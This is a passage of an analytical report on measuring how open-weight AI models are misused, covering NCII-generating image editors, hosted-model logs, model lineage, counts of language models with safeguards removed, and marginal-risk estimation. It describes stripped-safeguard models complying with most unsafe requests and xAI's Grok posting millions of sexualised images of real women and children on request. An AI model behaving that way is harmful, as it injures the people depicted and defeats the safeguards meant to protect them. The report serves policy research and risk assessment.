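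The labels are another source of error, especially for the smallest category. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't report how often Gemma 4 agreed with the human checkers. If Gemma 4 wrongly labelled 2% of the sexual requests involving adults as targeting a minor, about 15 of the 53 would be mistakes. It could also have missed some requests that did target a minor. The same error rate would barely affect the 73%.

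The figure is strong evidence that free, general-purpose image editors on a hub that does little to moderate them attract many attempts to sexualise people. It doesn't apply to Hugging Face as a whole, where most of the 2.9 million models have nothing to do with editing pictures, or to text-to-image models, whose users don't start from a photograph.

An earlier AI Forensics study of Grok shows how much the results depend on the tool studied and the total used to calculate the percentages. The Independent reported that about 2% of the Grok images depicted people who appeared to be 18 or younger and 6% involved public figures. The comparable decoy figures, as shares of all submissions, are 4.9% for minors and 3.6% for recognisable people. The comparison is still loose because the Grok study counted generated images, while the decoys recorded requests.

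### Hugging Face's reply

The researchers sent Hugging Face their findings before publication and included some of its feedback. The company's policy already banned sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face replied publicly through the magazine WIRED, and Senator Margaret Hassan summarised that reply in a letter of 30 July 2026, released by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to her summary, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had tried either and requested an answer by 20 August.

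The objection has some force, since outsiders write the code of each Space and can handle requests however they like. But a hub can test the tools without reading anybody's requests. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether apps can generate NCII, and reported that it had found Spaces that could. Such a test would identify which tools to review, though it wouldn't show how often people misuse them.

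Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### Logs from hosted language models

Companies that run open models for customers can study far more requests than a decoy can collect. OpenRouter passes requests on to hundreds of language models, both open and closed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Three of the five authors worked for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. The paper's description of the traffic as "representative" deserves some caution, because OpenRouter sells access to these models and benefits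 if readers think its traffic is typical of the market.

Researchers studying OpenRouter data had no access to the text of any request. OpenRouter sorted about 0.25% of requests into topics by running up to the first 1,000 characters of each through a Google classifier, and shared only the totals. The sample came from customers who had agreed to share their data in return for a discount. Topic data were available only from May 2025.

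By late 2025, open models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter. These were their main uses:

- roleplay, meaning interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, at about 52% of open-model tokens
- programming, at roughly 15 to 20%
- translation, general questions, education and other uses, each with a smaller share

Across open and closed models, 15.4% of roleplay tokens were labeled "Adult". If the proportion were the same for open models alone, adult roleplay would make up about 8% of their tokens. The actual share could well be higher, since the authors suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because they have fewer content filters.

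None of this measures what share of use is misuse. The classifier sorts by topic and has no category for harm. It would probably put a request for malware under programming and a fraudulent email under business writing, while adult roleplay between a consenting adult and a chatbot may harm nobody. Customers who planned to do something illegal also had an obvious reason to turn down the discount, which would keep them out of the sample.

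A category's share of use also depends on whether one counts tokens or requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones, because people paste in large amounts of code. If that held for open models, programming's 15 to 20% of tokens would be only about 6% of requests. Tokens are the sensible unit for a company paying for computing power, but someone assessing harm would usually prefer to count requests, since a short request can be as dangerous as a long one.

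People also used different models for very different things. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models, while programming made up 40 to 60% of the use of Alibaba's Qwen models, even though both companies are Chinese and publish their models' weights. A developer that predicts how a new open model will be used from one earlier model could therefore be badly wrong.

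The distribution also changes over time. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to more than half by late November. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that uses later OpenRouter data, reports 37% for programming and 26% for technology, followed by roleplay and science. Part of the apparent fall in programming may come from how each study grouped topics. In late 2025, programming made up a much smaller share of open-model tokens than of all tokens, but in the later data, programming and roleplay both had larger shares among open models than among closed ones.

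OpenRouter's data cover only the requests that customers send through it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small open models were losing share on the platform, but warned that these are the models people most often run themselves. Total use of small models could have been rising even as their share of OpenRouter's traffic fell.

### Scans, forums and surveys

Some home use becomes partly visible by accident. Programs for running language models often accept requests over a network so that the owner can use the model from another device. If the owner leaves that connection open to the internet without a password, anyone can reach it. Researchers can query large numbers of internet addresses and record which ones reply like a model server. Depending on the program, the reply may list the installed models and their sizes, and sometimes the owner's standing instructions to them.

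A scan of this kind can show that people have installed models with their safeguards removed on their own machines, which a download count can't. It doesn't show what they ask those models to do. A security researcher testing defences and a criminal writing fraudulent emails could have the same file installed. The sample is also unrepresentative, because the scan misses careful owners and anyone who runs the model in a program that accepts no outside connections. Researchers could learn more by trying to read stored conversations or sending their own prompts, but they would then be using someone else's computer without permission.

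People who can't run a model themselves sometimes ask someone who can. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studies online communities around synthetic NCII and distinguishes people who request images from those who generate and share them. The tools include photo editors, commercial websites and open models run on personal computers. Posts in these communities can therefore show some of the demand met by models on private machines, though not the activity of people who make images alone and keep them.

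Interviews with people who make sexual images can cover private use. An interviewer can ask which models someone runs at home, whether the images depict real people and why the person makes them. The answers can reveal uses that no classifier has a category for, but they are a poor basis for estimating proportions, because people who make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) have good reason to decline an interview or lie in one. If 3 of 30 interviewees admitted to making NCII, the true share among all people who make sexual images could easily be much higher or lower than 10%.

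Another approach is to ask potential victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. A survey like this can detect harm from any source, including a model run on a private computer. But people can't report images they don't know about, and many victims would not know which model the maker used. The survey is therefore better evidence of how common the harm is than of how much any particular model release contributed to it.

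### Why open weights can't report back

Developers cannot fill the gap by building telemetry into their models, because weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a separate program loads it. Users can choose from many such programs, most written by people with no connection to the developer. A developer can add telemetry to its own program, but users can switch to another, delete the reporting code or disconnect from the internet. A licence could require users to leave the telemetry on, but it would be as hard to enforce as Stable Diffusion's licence.

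Some people would leave the telemetry on anyway. Their records could be more misleading than no records, because people with something to hide would be the most likely to disable it. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 users make NCII. If 90 of those 100 disable the telemetry, along with 90 of the other 900 users, the developer receives records from 10 people who make NCII and 810 who don't. People who make NCII would then be 1.2% of the recorded users, although they are 10% of all users.

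Telemetry would also take away the privacy that makes open models useful to clinics and banks. Leaked records of private sexual requests could be used for blackmail, even if every request was lawful. To tell NCII from a lawful picture of an invented adult, a developer would often need to see the picture itself. It would end up holding intimate images of people who never consented, and possibly CSAM.

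Collecting less information reduces these risks but makes the records less useful. The AI Forensics decoys kept no account details, which protected visitors but made it impossible to count them. OpenRouter gave researchers only totals by topic, so they could not look for misuse within a topic. A program could collect even less by classifying each request on the user's own computer and sending back only a monthly count. That would be far less intrusive, but the user could still turn it off or alter the count.

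### Putting limits on the overall share

Even when most use is hidden, it is possible to work out the highest and lowest values that the overall misuse share could have. Let $f$ be the fraction of all use that someone has observed, $m$ the misuse share within it, and $u$ the unknown misuse share in the rest. The overall share $s$ is then

$$s = fm + (1-f)u$$

Since $u$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$fm \le s \le fm + (1-f)$$

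Suppose researchers can observe 20% of the images people make with a model, and 30% of those are misuse. The observed misuse makes up $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of all images. The overall share of misuse is therefore 6% if none of the hidden images are misuse, and $6\% + 80\% = 86\%$ if all of them are. Without further assumptions, the researchers can't narrow this range.

The gap between the two limits always equals the hidden fraction, here 80 points, so narrowing it requires observing more of the total. If half of all images were visible and the misuse share were still 30%, the limits would be 15% and 65%. Labelling more of the visible images or using a better classifier would make $m$ more accurate but would not narrow the gap.

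An assumption about hidden use can also narrow the range, if it is stated openly. If the misuse share among hidden images is between half and twice the visible share, it lies between 15% and 60%, and the overall share lies between 18% and 54%. Those bounds are hard to justify. The hidden share is probably higher than the visible one when the visible images come from a site that bans NCII, but it may well be lower when they come from a free, unmoderated editor that attracts people whom other tools have refused.

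For most open models, the observed fraction is a guess. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, with the visible misuse share still at 30%, the limits widen to 1.5% and 96.5%. The fraction also has to use the same unit as the misuse share, since a hosted service that handles a fifth of a model's tokens may not handle a fifth of its requests.

A minimum count of misuse is more robust than an estimate of its overall share, because it doesn't depend on how much use is hidden. If researchers observe 2 million images in a month and correctly label 30% as misuse, people made at least 600,000 such images, whether the total was 10 million or 100 million. A developer can use that minimum when deciding about its next release, even without knowing the overall share.

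## Linking derived models to the model they came from

Most of the misuse in public records involves derived models, such as a LoRA of an actress or a language model that no longer refuses anything, but the developer has to decide about the base model. To use the records for that decision, someone has to trace each derived model to its base model, then judge how much of the misuse the base model's release explains.

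### Declared parents

People who upload a derived model to Hugging Face can name its parent in a tag. The tag also gives the type of change: fine-tuning, an adapter, a merge with another model, or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to make the file smaller. Anyone can use these tags to draw a family tree with the base model at its root.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, linked derived models to their parents across the 1.86 million models then on the site. One IBM language model had 146 descendants. Eighteen were its direct children, and only two of those had children of their own. A few lineages ran to almost 40 generations. The model with the most children was a version of Flux, whose release coincided with the jump in deepfake uploads to Civitai in August 2024.

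Models derived from other derived models matter for measuring use as well as for mapping the family tree. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original.

Laufer and colleagues found that a child's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that software had partly written the descriptions of about 30% of derived models. In 15% of parent-child pairs the licence changed, usually to a looser one. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the terms too. Yet when a Gemma model's child has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such rules. A derived model's licence is therefore poor evidence of what the original developer allowed.

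The size of a family also depends on what counts as one base model. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and Hugging Face's tags usually treat each size as a separate base model. Kamachee and colleagues, who studied video models, instead put every size, version and derived model with the same name into one family. Depending on the method, a developer could look like the source of one large problem or several small ones.

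### Missing and false lineage

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent, and nobody has to check that the named parent is the right one. These gaps could distort comparisons between base models, because they probably aren't equally common in every family and for every purpose. People who upload abusive models have more reason than others to leave the model page blank.

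Re-uploads also make models harder to trace. Kamachee and colleagues report that after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of these models and put them on Hugging Face. A re-uploaded model gets a new page with a new date, a download count that starts at zero and whatever parent model the new uploader names. A monthly count of uploads would show a burst of new deepfake models on Hugging Face, although people had made them earlier for Civitai.

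Researchers can fill some of the gaps by comparing models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's and far from those of unrelated models. Researchers can link each model to its nearest neighbours, then use clues such as upload dates to work out which came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a graph of more than 500 models this way. That is tiny compared with Hugging Face, but a hub already holds all the files and could run the comparison on the models it is worried about.

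Merged models are harder to link because they have more than one parent. Suppose someone merges a descendant of Meta's Llama with a descendant of a model from the French company Mistral, and people misuse the result. Counting it under both families makes the family totals add up to more than the number of models. Counting half under each is a guess, because one parent may have supplied nearly all of the behaviour at issue. This is mainly a problem for language models, among which Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common as among vision models. Most derived image generators are adapters, not merges.

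Comparing weights also fails when someone trains a model on another model's output. The new model may behave much like the old one without containing any of its weights.

### From a link to blame

A correct link shows that someone built the derived model on a particular base, but not how much the base contributed to the harm, which varies by case. A LoRA of an actress gets her face from the training pictures, but it relies on the base model for realism and perhaps for the ability to draw nudity. A language model with its safeguards removed gets nearly all its knowledge from the base, and the person who altered it removed only the refusals. The link also can't show what the maker would have done if the developer had never released that base, which is a question about marginal risk.

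A widely used base model has many derived models, so it will also have many abusive ones. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of language models without safeguards, traces 38% of the models it found to Chinese base models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. It concludes that people chose Qwen mainly because it was widely used. A raw count of abusive derived models would therefore make Qwen look bad for being popular. A fairer measure is whether a base model's share of harmful use is larger than its share of harmless use.

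### Ten families of video models

Kamachee and colleagues made that comparison for video models, in a paper from December 2025 that they revised in 2026. They picked ten open-weight families that had passed 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. For each family they estimated two market shares, one of NSFW material and one of SFW ("safe for work") material, and divided the first by the second:

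$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{NSFW market share}}{\text{SFW market share}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the family has a larger part of the NSFW market than of the SFW one. They used three kinds of source:

- mentions of each model's name in six Reddit forums, three SFW and three NSFW
- models for each family on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models
- videos on Civitai made with each family

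On the second source, Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 61.96% of the NSFW results and 41.20% of the SFW results, so its ratio was 61.96 / 41.20 = 1.50. These are the ratios for the four families that the researchers describe as disproportionately NSFW:

| Family | Reddit mentions | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure |
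| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The other six scored below 1 on every source that had a figure for them. Only Wan 2.x scored above 1 on all three sources, so the evidence against it is much stronger than the evidence against the other three in the table.

The ratio can be unstable when a family's shares are small. By this measure, LTX-Video looks like one of the least NSFW families on Reddit and among videos, but the most NSFW of all ten among models. The difference could be real, for instance if a few people published many NSFW adapters for LTX-Video that hardly anyone used. But LTX-Video had only 5.85% of the NSFW models and 2.51% of the SFW ones, and with shares that low, a difference of a few percentage points in either can move the ratio from well below 1 to well above it.

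Search results are a rough measure. A Reddit post that calls a model useless still counts as a mention. Some of the search terms were also ordinary words, including "mochi" for the Mochi 1 family and "Cosmos" for the Cosmos family. Mochi 1 had 13.60% of the SFW models but only 0.70% of the NSFW ones, and some of the SFW results may have been models for drawing rice cakes or characters called Mochi.

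The ratio also has a ceiling, because no family can have more than 100% of the NSFW market. Wan 2.x accounted for 90.62% of the SFW videos, so its ratio could not have exceeded 100 / 90.62 = 1.10. Its score of 1.04 looks neutral but is near the maximum. One way round this is to compare Wan 2.x with everything else on the same source:

$$\frac{94.08 / 5.92}{90.62 / 9.38} \approx 1.6$$

Wan 2.x's ratio of NSFW to SFW videos was about 1.6 times that of the other families combined. The gap between its scores on Reddit and among videos is therefore partly due to how the scores are calculated.

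### Why the ratio is not a misuse share

The ratio compares families with each other. It doesn't give the fraction of any family's use that is NSFW, because that also depends on how much NSFW material there is on the source overall. For any family,

$$\frac{\text{its NSFW items}}{\text{its SFW items}} = \text{ratio} \times \frac{\text{all NSFW items}}{\text{all SFW items}}$$

The ratio of 1.50 for Wan 2.x is consistent with different shares of NSFW models, depending on the mix in the source as a whole. If the source had one NSFW model for every nine SFW ones, Wan 2.x would have 1.5 for every nine, and 14% of its models would be NSFW. If the source had equal numbers of both, 60% of Wan 2.x models would be NSFW.

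A comparison with a closed model shows how easily the two measures get mixed up. Kamachee and colleagues also looked at Reddit mentions of Grok's video generator and give an "NSFW-to-SFW ratio" of 0.58, against 1.39 for Wan 2.x and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. The last two figures are each 0.55 times the ones in their main results (2.54 and 1.90). The most likely explanation is that they divided numbers of mentions here, not market shares, and that the ten open families together had 0.55 NSFW mentions for each SFW one. If so, Grok's ratio was well below that of Wan 2.x but slightly above that of the ten open families combined, and 58% of the mentions of Wan 2.x were NSFW. That percentage isn't a misuse share, because the researchers chose which forums to search and half of them were NSFW forums.

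### NSFW use as a proxy for NCII

Kamachee and colleagues measured NSFW material because searching for NCII directly would have raised legal and ethical problems. They assume that people who use a model heavily for NSFW material also use it heavily for NCII. They acknowledge that some NSFW videos are cartoons, which weakens the measure, but say that none of the ten families seemed to be used unusually often for cartoons. This is an impression from looking at videos, and they give no count.

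The proxy ranks models correctly only if NCII makes up a similar fraction of each model's NSFW output. Suppose model A has 60% of the NSFW market and 2% of its NSFW videos are NCII, while model B has 10% of the market and 30% of its NSFW videos are NCII. B then produces two and a half times as much NCII as A, although A looks six times worse by the proxy.

Different kinds of tool can differ by that much. Only about 1% of the NSFW requests among Civitai's paid bounties asked for a deepfake, while 83% of the sexual requests to AI Forensics' decoy editors sought to sexualise the person in the picture. The known flaws in those two figures are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Users of the editors started from a photograph of a person, while most people placing bounties wanted something other than a deepfake.

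Video models differ in the same way. Some generate video from text alone, while others can animate a photograph, which makes them far more useful for targeting a particular person. The proxy is most believable when comparing two models that take the same kind of input and produce equally realistic video. It is weakest on Civitai, because the search came after the site's ban and the remaining NSFW models were those least likely to be advertised for NCII.

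### Counting safeguard-removed language models

With language models, researchers have mostly counted the derived models themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site had over 6,500 models with tags advertising that someone had removed the safeguards. Three earlier counts were higher:

- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories in September 2025.
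- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 models in July 2025.
- 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026.

The counts differ because the researchers counted different things, not because the number fell by half in the months before July 2026. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for keywords including "roleplay", which would also catch models that nobody had altered to stop them refusing. 10a Labs included repackaged copies, which made up two thirds of its total. Only 3,471 of its repositories were original safeguard-removed models. It also used GPT-5 to classify the repositories and had no one check the results.

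Lin and colleagues linked models to their parents and training data, then trained software to label each model partly according to its relatives. On models with known labels, the software was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search. But they were looking for models that lack safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from Mistral. It accounts for about a ninth of the total, which is about 179 million downloads based on their average of 15,461 per model. The total is therefore a badly misleading measure of downloads of models whose safeguards were removed.

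Counting models by family can link a model to a release it didn't come from. Sokhansanj assigned about half of the repositories to Llama, partly by reading each model's architecture from its files. In 10a Labs' percentages, Llama's share is around 30%. The difference may be due to the different periods covered, or to other developers having trained their own models using Llama's published design. Such a model has Llama's architecture but none of Meta's weights, so its misuse isn't evidence about Meta's decision to release them.

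### What the counts say about use

The counts show that people can remove a language model's safeguards and that many have published the results. The labels are reasonably accurate. In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, and unaltered ones with 19%. 10a Labs reports that in 79 days one account published models from 72 families with their safeguards removed. A developer should expect people to do the same to a new release.

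*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026, so 6,500 would be only about 0.24% of the hub. The repositories that Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular version of Qwen. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made those downloads, and one person may download a model again for every new machine.

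The number of models can also rise without any change in demand. In late 2025 someone released a tool that automates the removal of safeguards, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338. 10a Labs compared this with the number of new apps on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that were built to work with safeguard-removed models. That number had started to rise in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install. App-building therefore seems to depend more on how easy the models are to install than on how many there are.

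The apps give some idea of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75%, which it called ambiguous, included general chatbots and tools for processing documents. The apps averaged about seven GitHub stars each, which suggests that most had few followers. An app's code also doesn't show how many people run it or what they type.

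People who know these models well disagree about what their existence implies. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely available models of this kind are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, said that doing so "turns a model into an answering machine". Both could be right. A maker's stated purpose sometimes answers the question, as with a model marketed for cyberattacks that Hugging Face took down in October 2026, but most makers state no such purpose on the model's page.

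In April 2026, researchers demonstrated safeguard-removed models to members of the US House of Representatives, and one congressman afterward warned about weapons of mass destruction (WYSU, 2026). The demonstration showed what the models could do but didn't measure how often people ask them to do it. Hosted services can't provide that figure, because people run these models almost entirely on their own machines. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models had had its safeguards removed.

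## Estimating the harm a release adds

Someone who makes NCII with an open model might have made it with another tool if the developer had kept the weights private. Estimating the marginal risk of a release therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the release, which nobody can observe.

### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step method for estimating the harm a release adds, adapted from how computer security experts analyse threats. An analyst works through the steps separately for each kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues also checked how far seven earlier studies had completed the steps. Each study covered a different kind of misuse, including phishing emails, disinformation and NCII.

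| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Studies that did so fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this misuse there is without open models | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits it | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given those defences | 1 | 2 | 4 |
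| 5. New defences | How easily society can defend against the addition | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Only the study of CSAM completed all six. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM on online forums, and that most computer-generated CSAM came from versions of Stable Diffusion. The study came out in 2023, after Stable Diffusion's release, so the share without open models was probably lower. The NCII study, a 2023 report by Santiago Lakatos of the research company Graphika, linked the growing use of NCII services to open models. But it did not compare those models with closed ones or with Photoshop, so it couldn't show how much of the growth depended on them. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it isn't enough on its own to show that open models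 add to the risk.

They also worked through the steps for NCII. The threat comes from individuals and organised groups who target people they know as well as public figures. The existing risk was substantial, because people had long used Photoshop, and later face-swapping software, to make such images. Users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Existing defences did little to stop people making the images, since the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. But social media platforms could limit distribution, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known images.

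Open models added to this risk in two ways. People could fine-tune them to depict a chosen person and share the result, which others could then use without any skill in editing pictures. Users could also easily get around limits that closed developers could enforce. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop image models from spreading, because many run on a phone or laptop, but they thought hubs could crack down on derived models tailored for NCII. The main uncertainty was how much new defences would help, because people would go on misusing the models they already had and could share the images on small or encrypted platforms.

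Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of NCII. Their evidence for the fourth step is that people had made vast amounts of NCII with open models and that the models were easier to use than Photoshop. The reasoning is convincing, but they don't quantify the marginal risk because they don't estimate how many of the images people would have made without open models.

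### The formula

The same idea can be written as a formula. For each kind of misuse $k$, let $s_k$ be the severity of one instance. The harm that a release adds is then

$$\text{added harm} = \sum_k s_k \left(U_k^{\text{with}} - U_k^{\text{without}}\right)$$

where $U_k^{\text{with}}$ is the amount of that misuse if the developer releases the model and $U_k^{\text{without}}$ is the amount if it doesn't. Both amounts cover every tool, not just the new model. Images that people would make with other tools in either case appear in both amounts and cancel out.

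Suppose people make 1,000 harmful images a day with a newly released model. If they would have made 700 of them with older tools, the release adds 300 a day, but if they would have made only 100, it adds 900. Records of downloads, posted images and requests to hosted tools would be identical in both cases, because they all come from the world in which the release happened. Better measurement can make the count of 1,000 more accurate, but it can't show how many of those images people would have made without the release.

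This example assumes that an image does the same harm whichever tool produced it. Older tools may produce cruder fakes that fewer people believe. If the 700 older images were each half as harmful, they would count as 350, and the release would add as much harm as 650 of the new images instead of 300.

Severity also affects how much each kind of misuse counts. If one kind of image is 50 times as severe as another, six extra images of the first kind count as much as 300 of the second. Leaving out a rare but severe kind could therefore change the total a lot.

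The estimate of added harm should be an absolute amount, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Likewise, the same 300 extra images a day would be a 43% increase on 700 but a 0.3% increase on 100,000.

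### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe the second number, so analysts have to infer it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this for risks from language models. The first step is to estimate each risk as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and have an expert in the field review the estimate. For NCII, the equivalent is to count how many such images people were making before a release and allow for growth that would have happened anyway.

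Researchers can estimate the harm a release adds only if someone measured harmful use beforehand. Suppose they had found 200 harmful images a day before the release, and demand could not plausibly have raised that above 300 by now without the new model. If people now make 1,000 a day with the new model alone, the release added at least 700. An upper limit on the harm expected without the release is enough to set a lower limit on the harm it added, so developers and hubs have a reason to collect data before a release as well as after.

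Misuse can rise after a release for other reasons, so the rise alone doesn't measure the harm the release added. Kamachee and colleagues note that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover closed tools as well as open ones, and include offences other than generating images, such as using AI to write grooming guides. People may also have become more likely to report. Both years came after Stable Diffusion's release, so the figures don't show what would have happened without it.

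An analyst can often give only a range. If the baseline is somewhere between 100 and 700 images a day, the release adds between 300 and 900. A developer that would refuse to add even 300 can decide without narrowing the range, but one that would accept 300 and not 900 has to narrow it. More data on how people use the model now won't help with that.

### Choosing a baseline

"Without the release" can mean several different things. In this invented example, people again make 1,000 harmful images a day with the new model.

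| Baseline | Harmful images a day without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools, only manual editing | 50 | 950 |
| Closed AI models too | 200 | 800 |
| Closed models and the open ones already released | 900 | 100 |

In 2022 these baselines would have been close together. According to Kamachee and colleagues, manual editing took time and experience, and earlier AI generators were inconsistent and often easy to recognise as fake. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed image generator. It filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the output and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some NSFW images from the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make NCII of particular people. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later,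 there was no comparable open model, so most of the NCII made with it probably would not have been made otherwise. By the time Flux came out in 2024, people already had Stable Diffusion and thousands of deepfake models built on it.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should include in its baseline the open models people already have, because it can't take those away. If it is choosing between publishing the weights and offering the same model through an API, it should compare those two options. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer must then check how well the API's safeguards work in practice instead of assuming that a closed release is safe. A legislator who wants to know how much harm AI image tools do altogether needs a baseline with no AI.

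Developers don't use a consistent baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Two companies can therefore both report a small marginal risk but have measured it against different baselines.

Companies also tend to compare what models can do, which is easier than estimating what people would have done. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it compared the model with others on questions about biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. These results are good evidence that the ability was already available. Such comparisons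 are much less useful for NCII, because people could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop, but doing so took much more skill and time.

Baselines also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no attackers who had successfully used the models this way. That judgment is weak evidence about models released in 2026. By August of that year, according to Semafor, the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

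An analyst can try to account for models that don't exist yet. If another developer is certain to publish an equally good image model in six months, a release that adds 300 harmful images a day does so for only about 180 days, for a total of about 54,000 images. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning could lead all companies to behave recklessly because each expects the others to. The second developer may also be waiting to see what the first one does, in which case the first release makes the second more likely.

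### The Grok episode

Grok, xAI's closed chatbot, has a public account on the social network X that alters pictures at users' request and posts the results. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Their newspaper, The New York Times, had AI models classify 525,000 of the images and reporters check a selection. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

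The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a higher estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the nonprofit estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample included so few, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

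Neither total is a count of NCII. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the nonprofit counted images of people in swimwear as sexualized, and its total included men as well as women and children. Some people may have requested the images of themselves. But many users altered photographs of real women without their consent, and some of those women objected publicly.

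The episode is unusual because there are counts from before and after the surge. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, Grok would still have posted about 1.5 million more sexualised images of women in the second period. Some users might otherwise have used another tool, so the rise across all tools could be smaller. Conger and colleagues date the surge to Musk's post, so publicity and ease of use can greatly increase misuse even when people already have tools that can do the same thing.

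The episode shows that misuse of closed models can be substantial and that it varies by company. A baseline that assumes DALL-E 2's safeguards is very different from one that assumes Grok's in early January. Casper and colleagues still think it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

The baseline can also change within days. On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to some paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. These limits didn't apply to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

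A temporary failure at a company with a closed model is a poor baseline for judging a permanent release. Suppose a developer was deciding in the first week of January whether to publish an image model that people would use to make 1,000 harmful images a day. The developer might have argued that users would make 900 of them with Grok anyway, so the release would add only 100. If Grok's new limits then cut that 900 to 200, the release would be adding 800 a day, and the developer could not withdraw it.

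The episode also doesn't show that people make more NCII with closed models than with open ones. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with a large deepfake forum, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. This compares images, many of people in swimwear, with explicit videos, and it leaves out everything that people made with open models and never posted.

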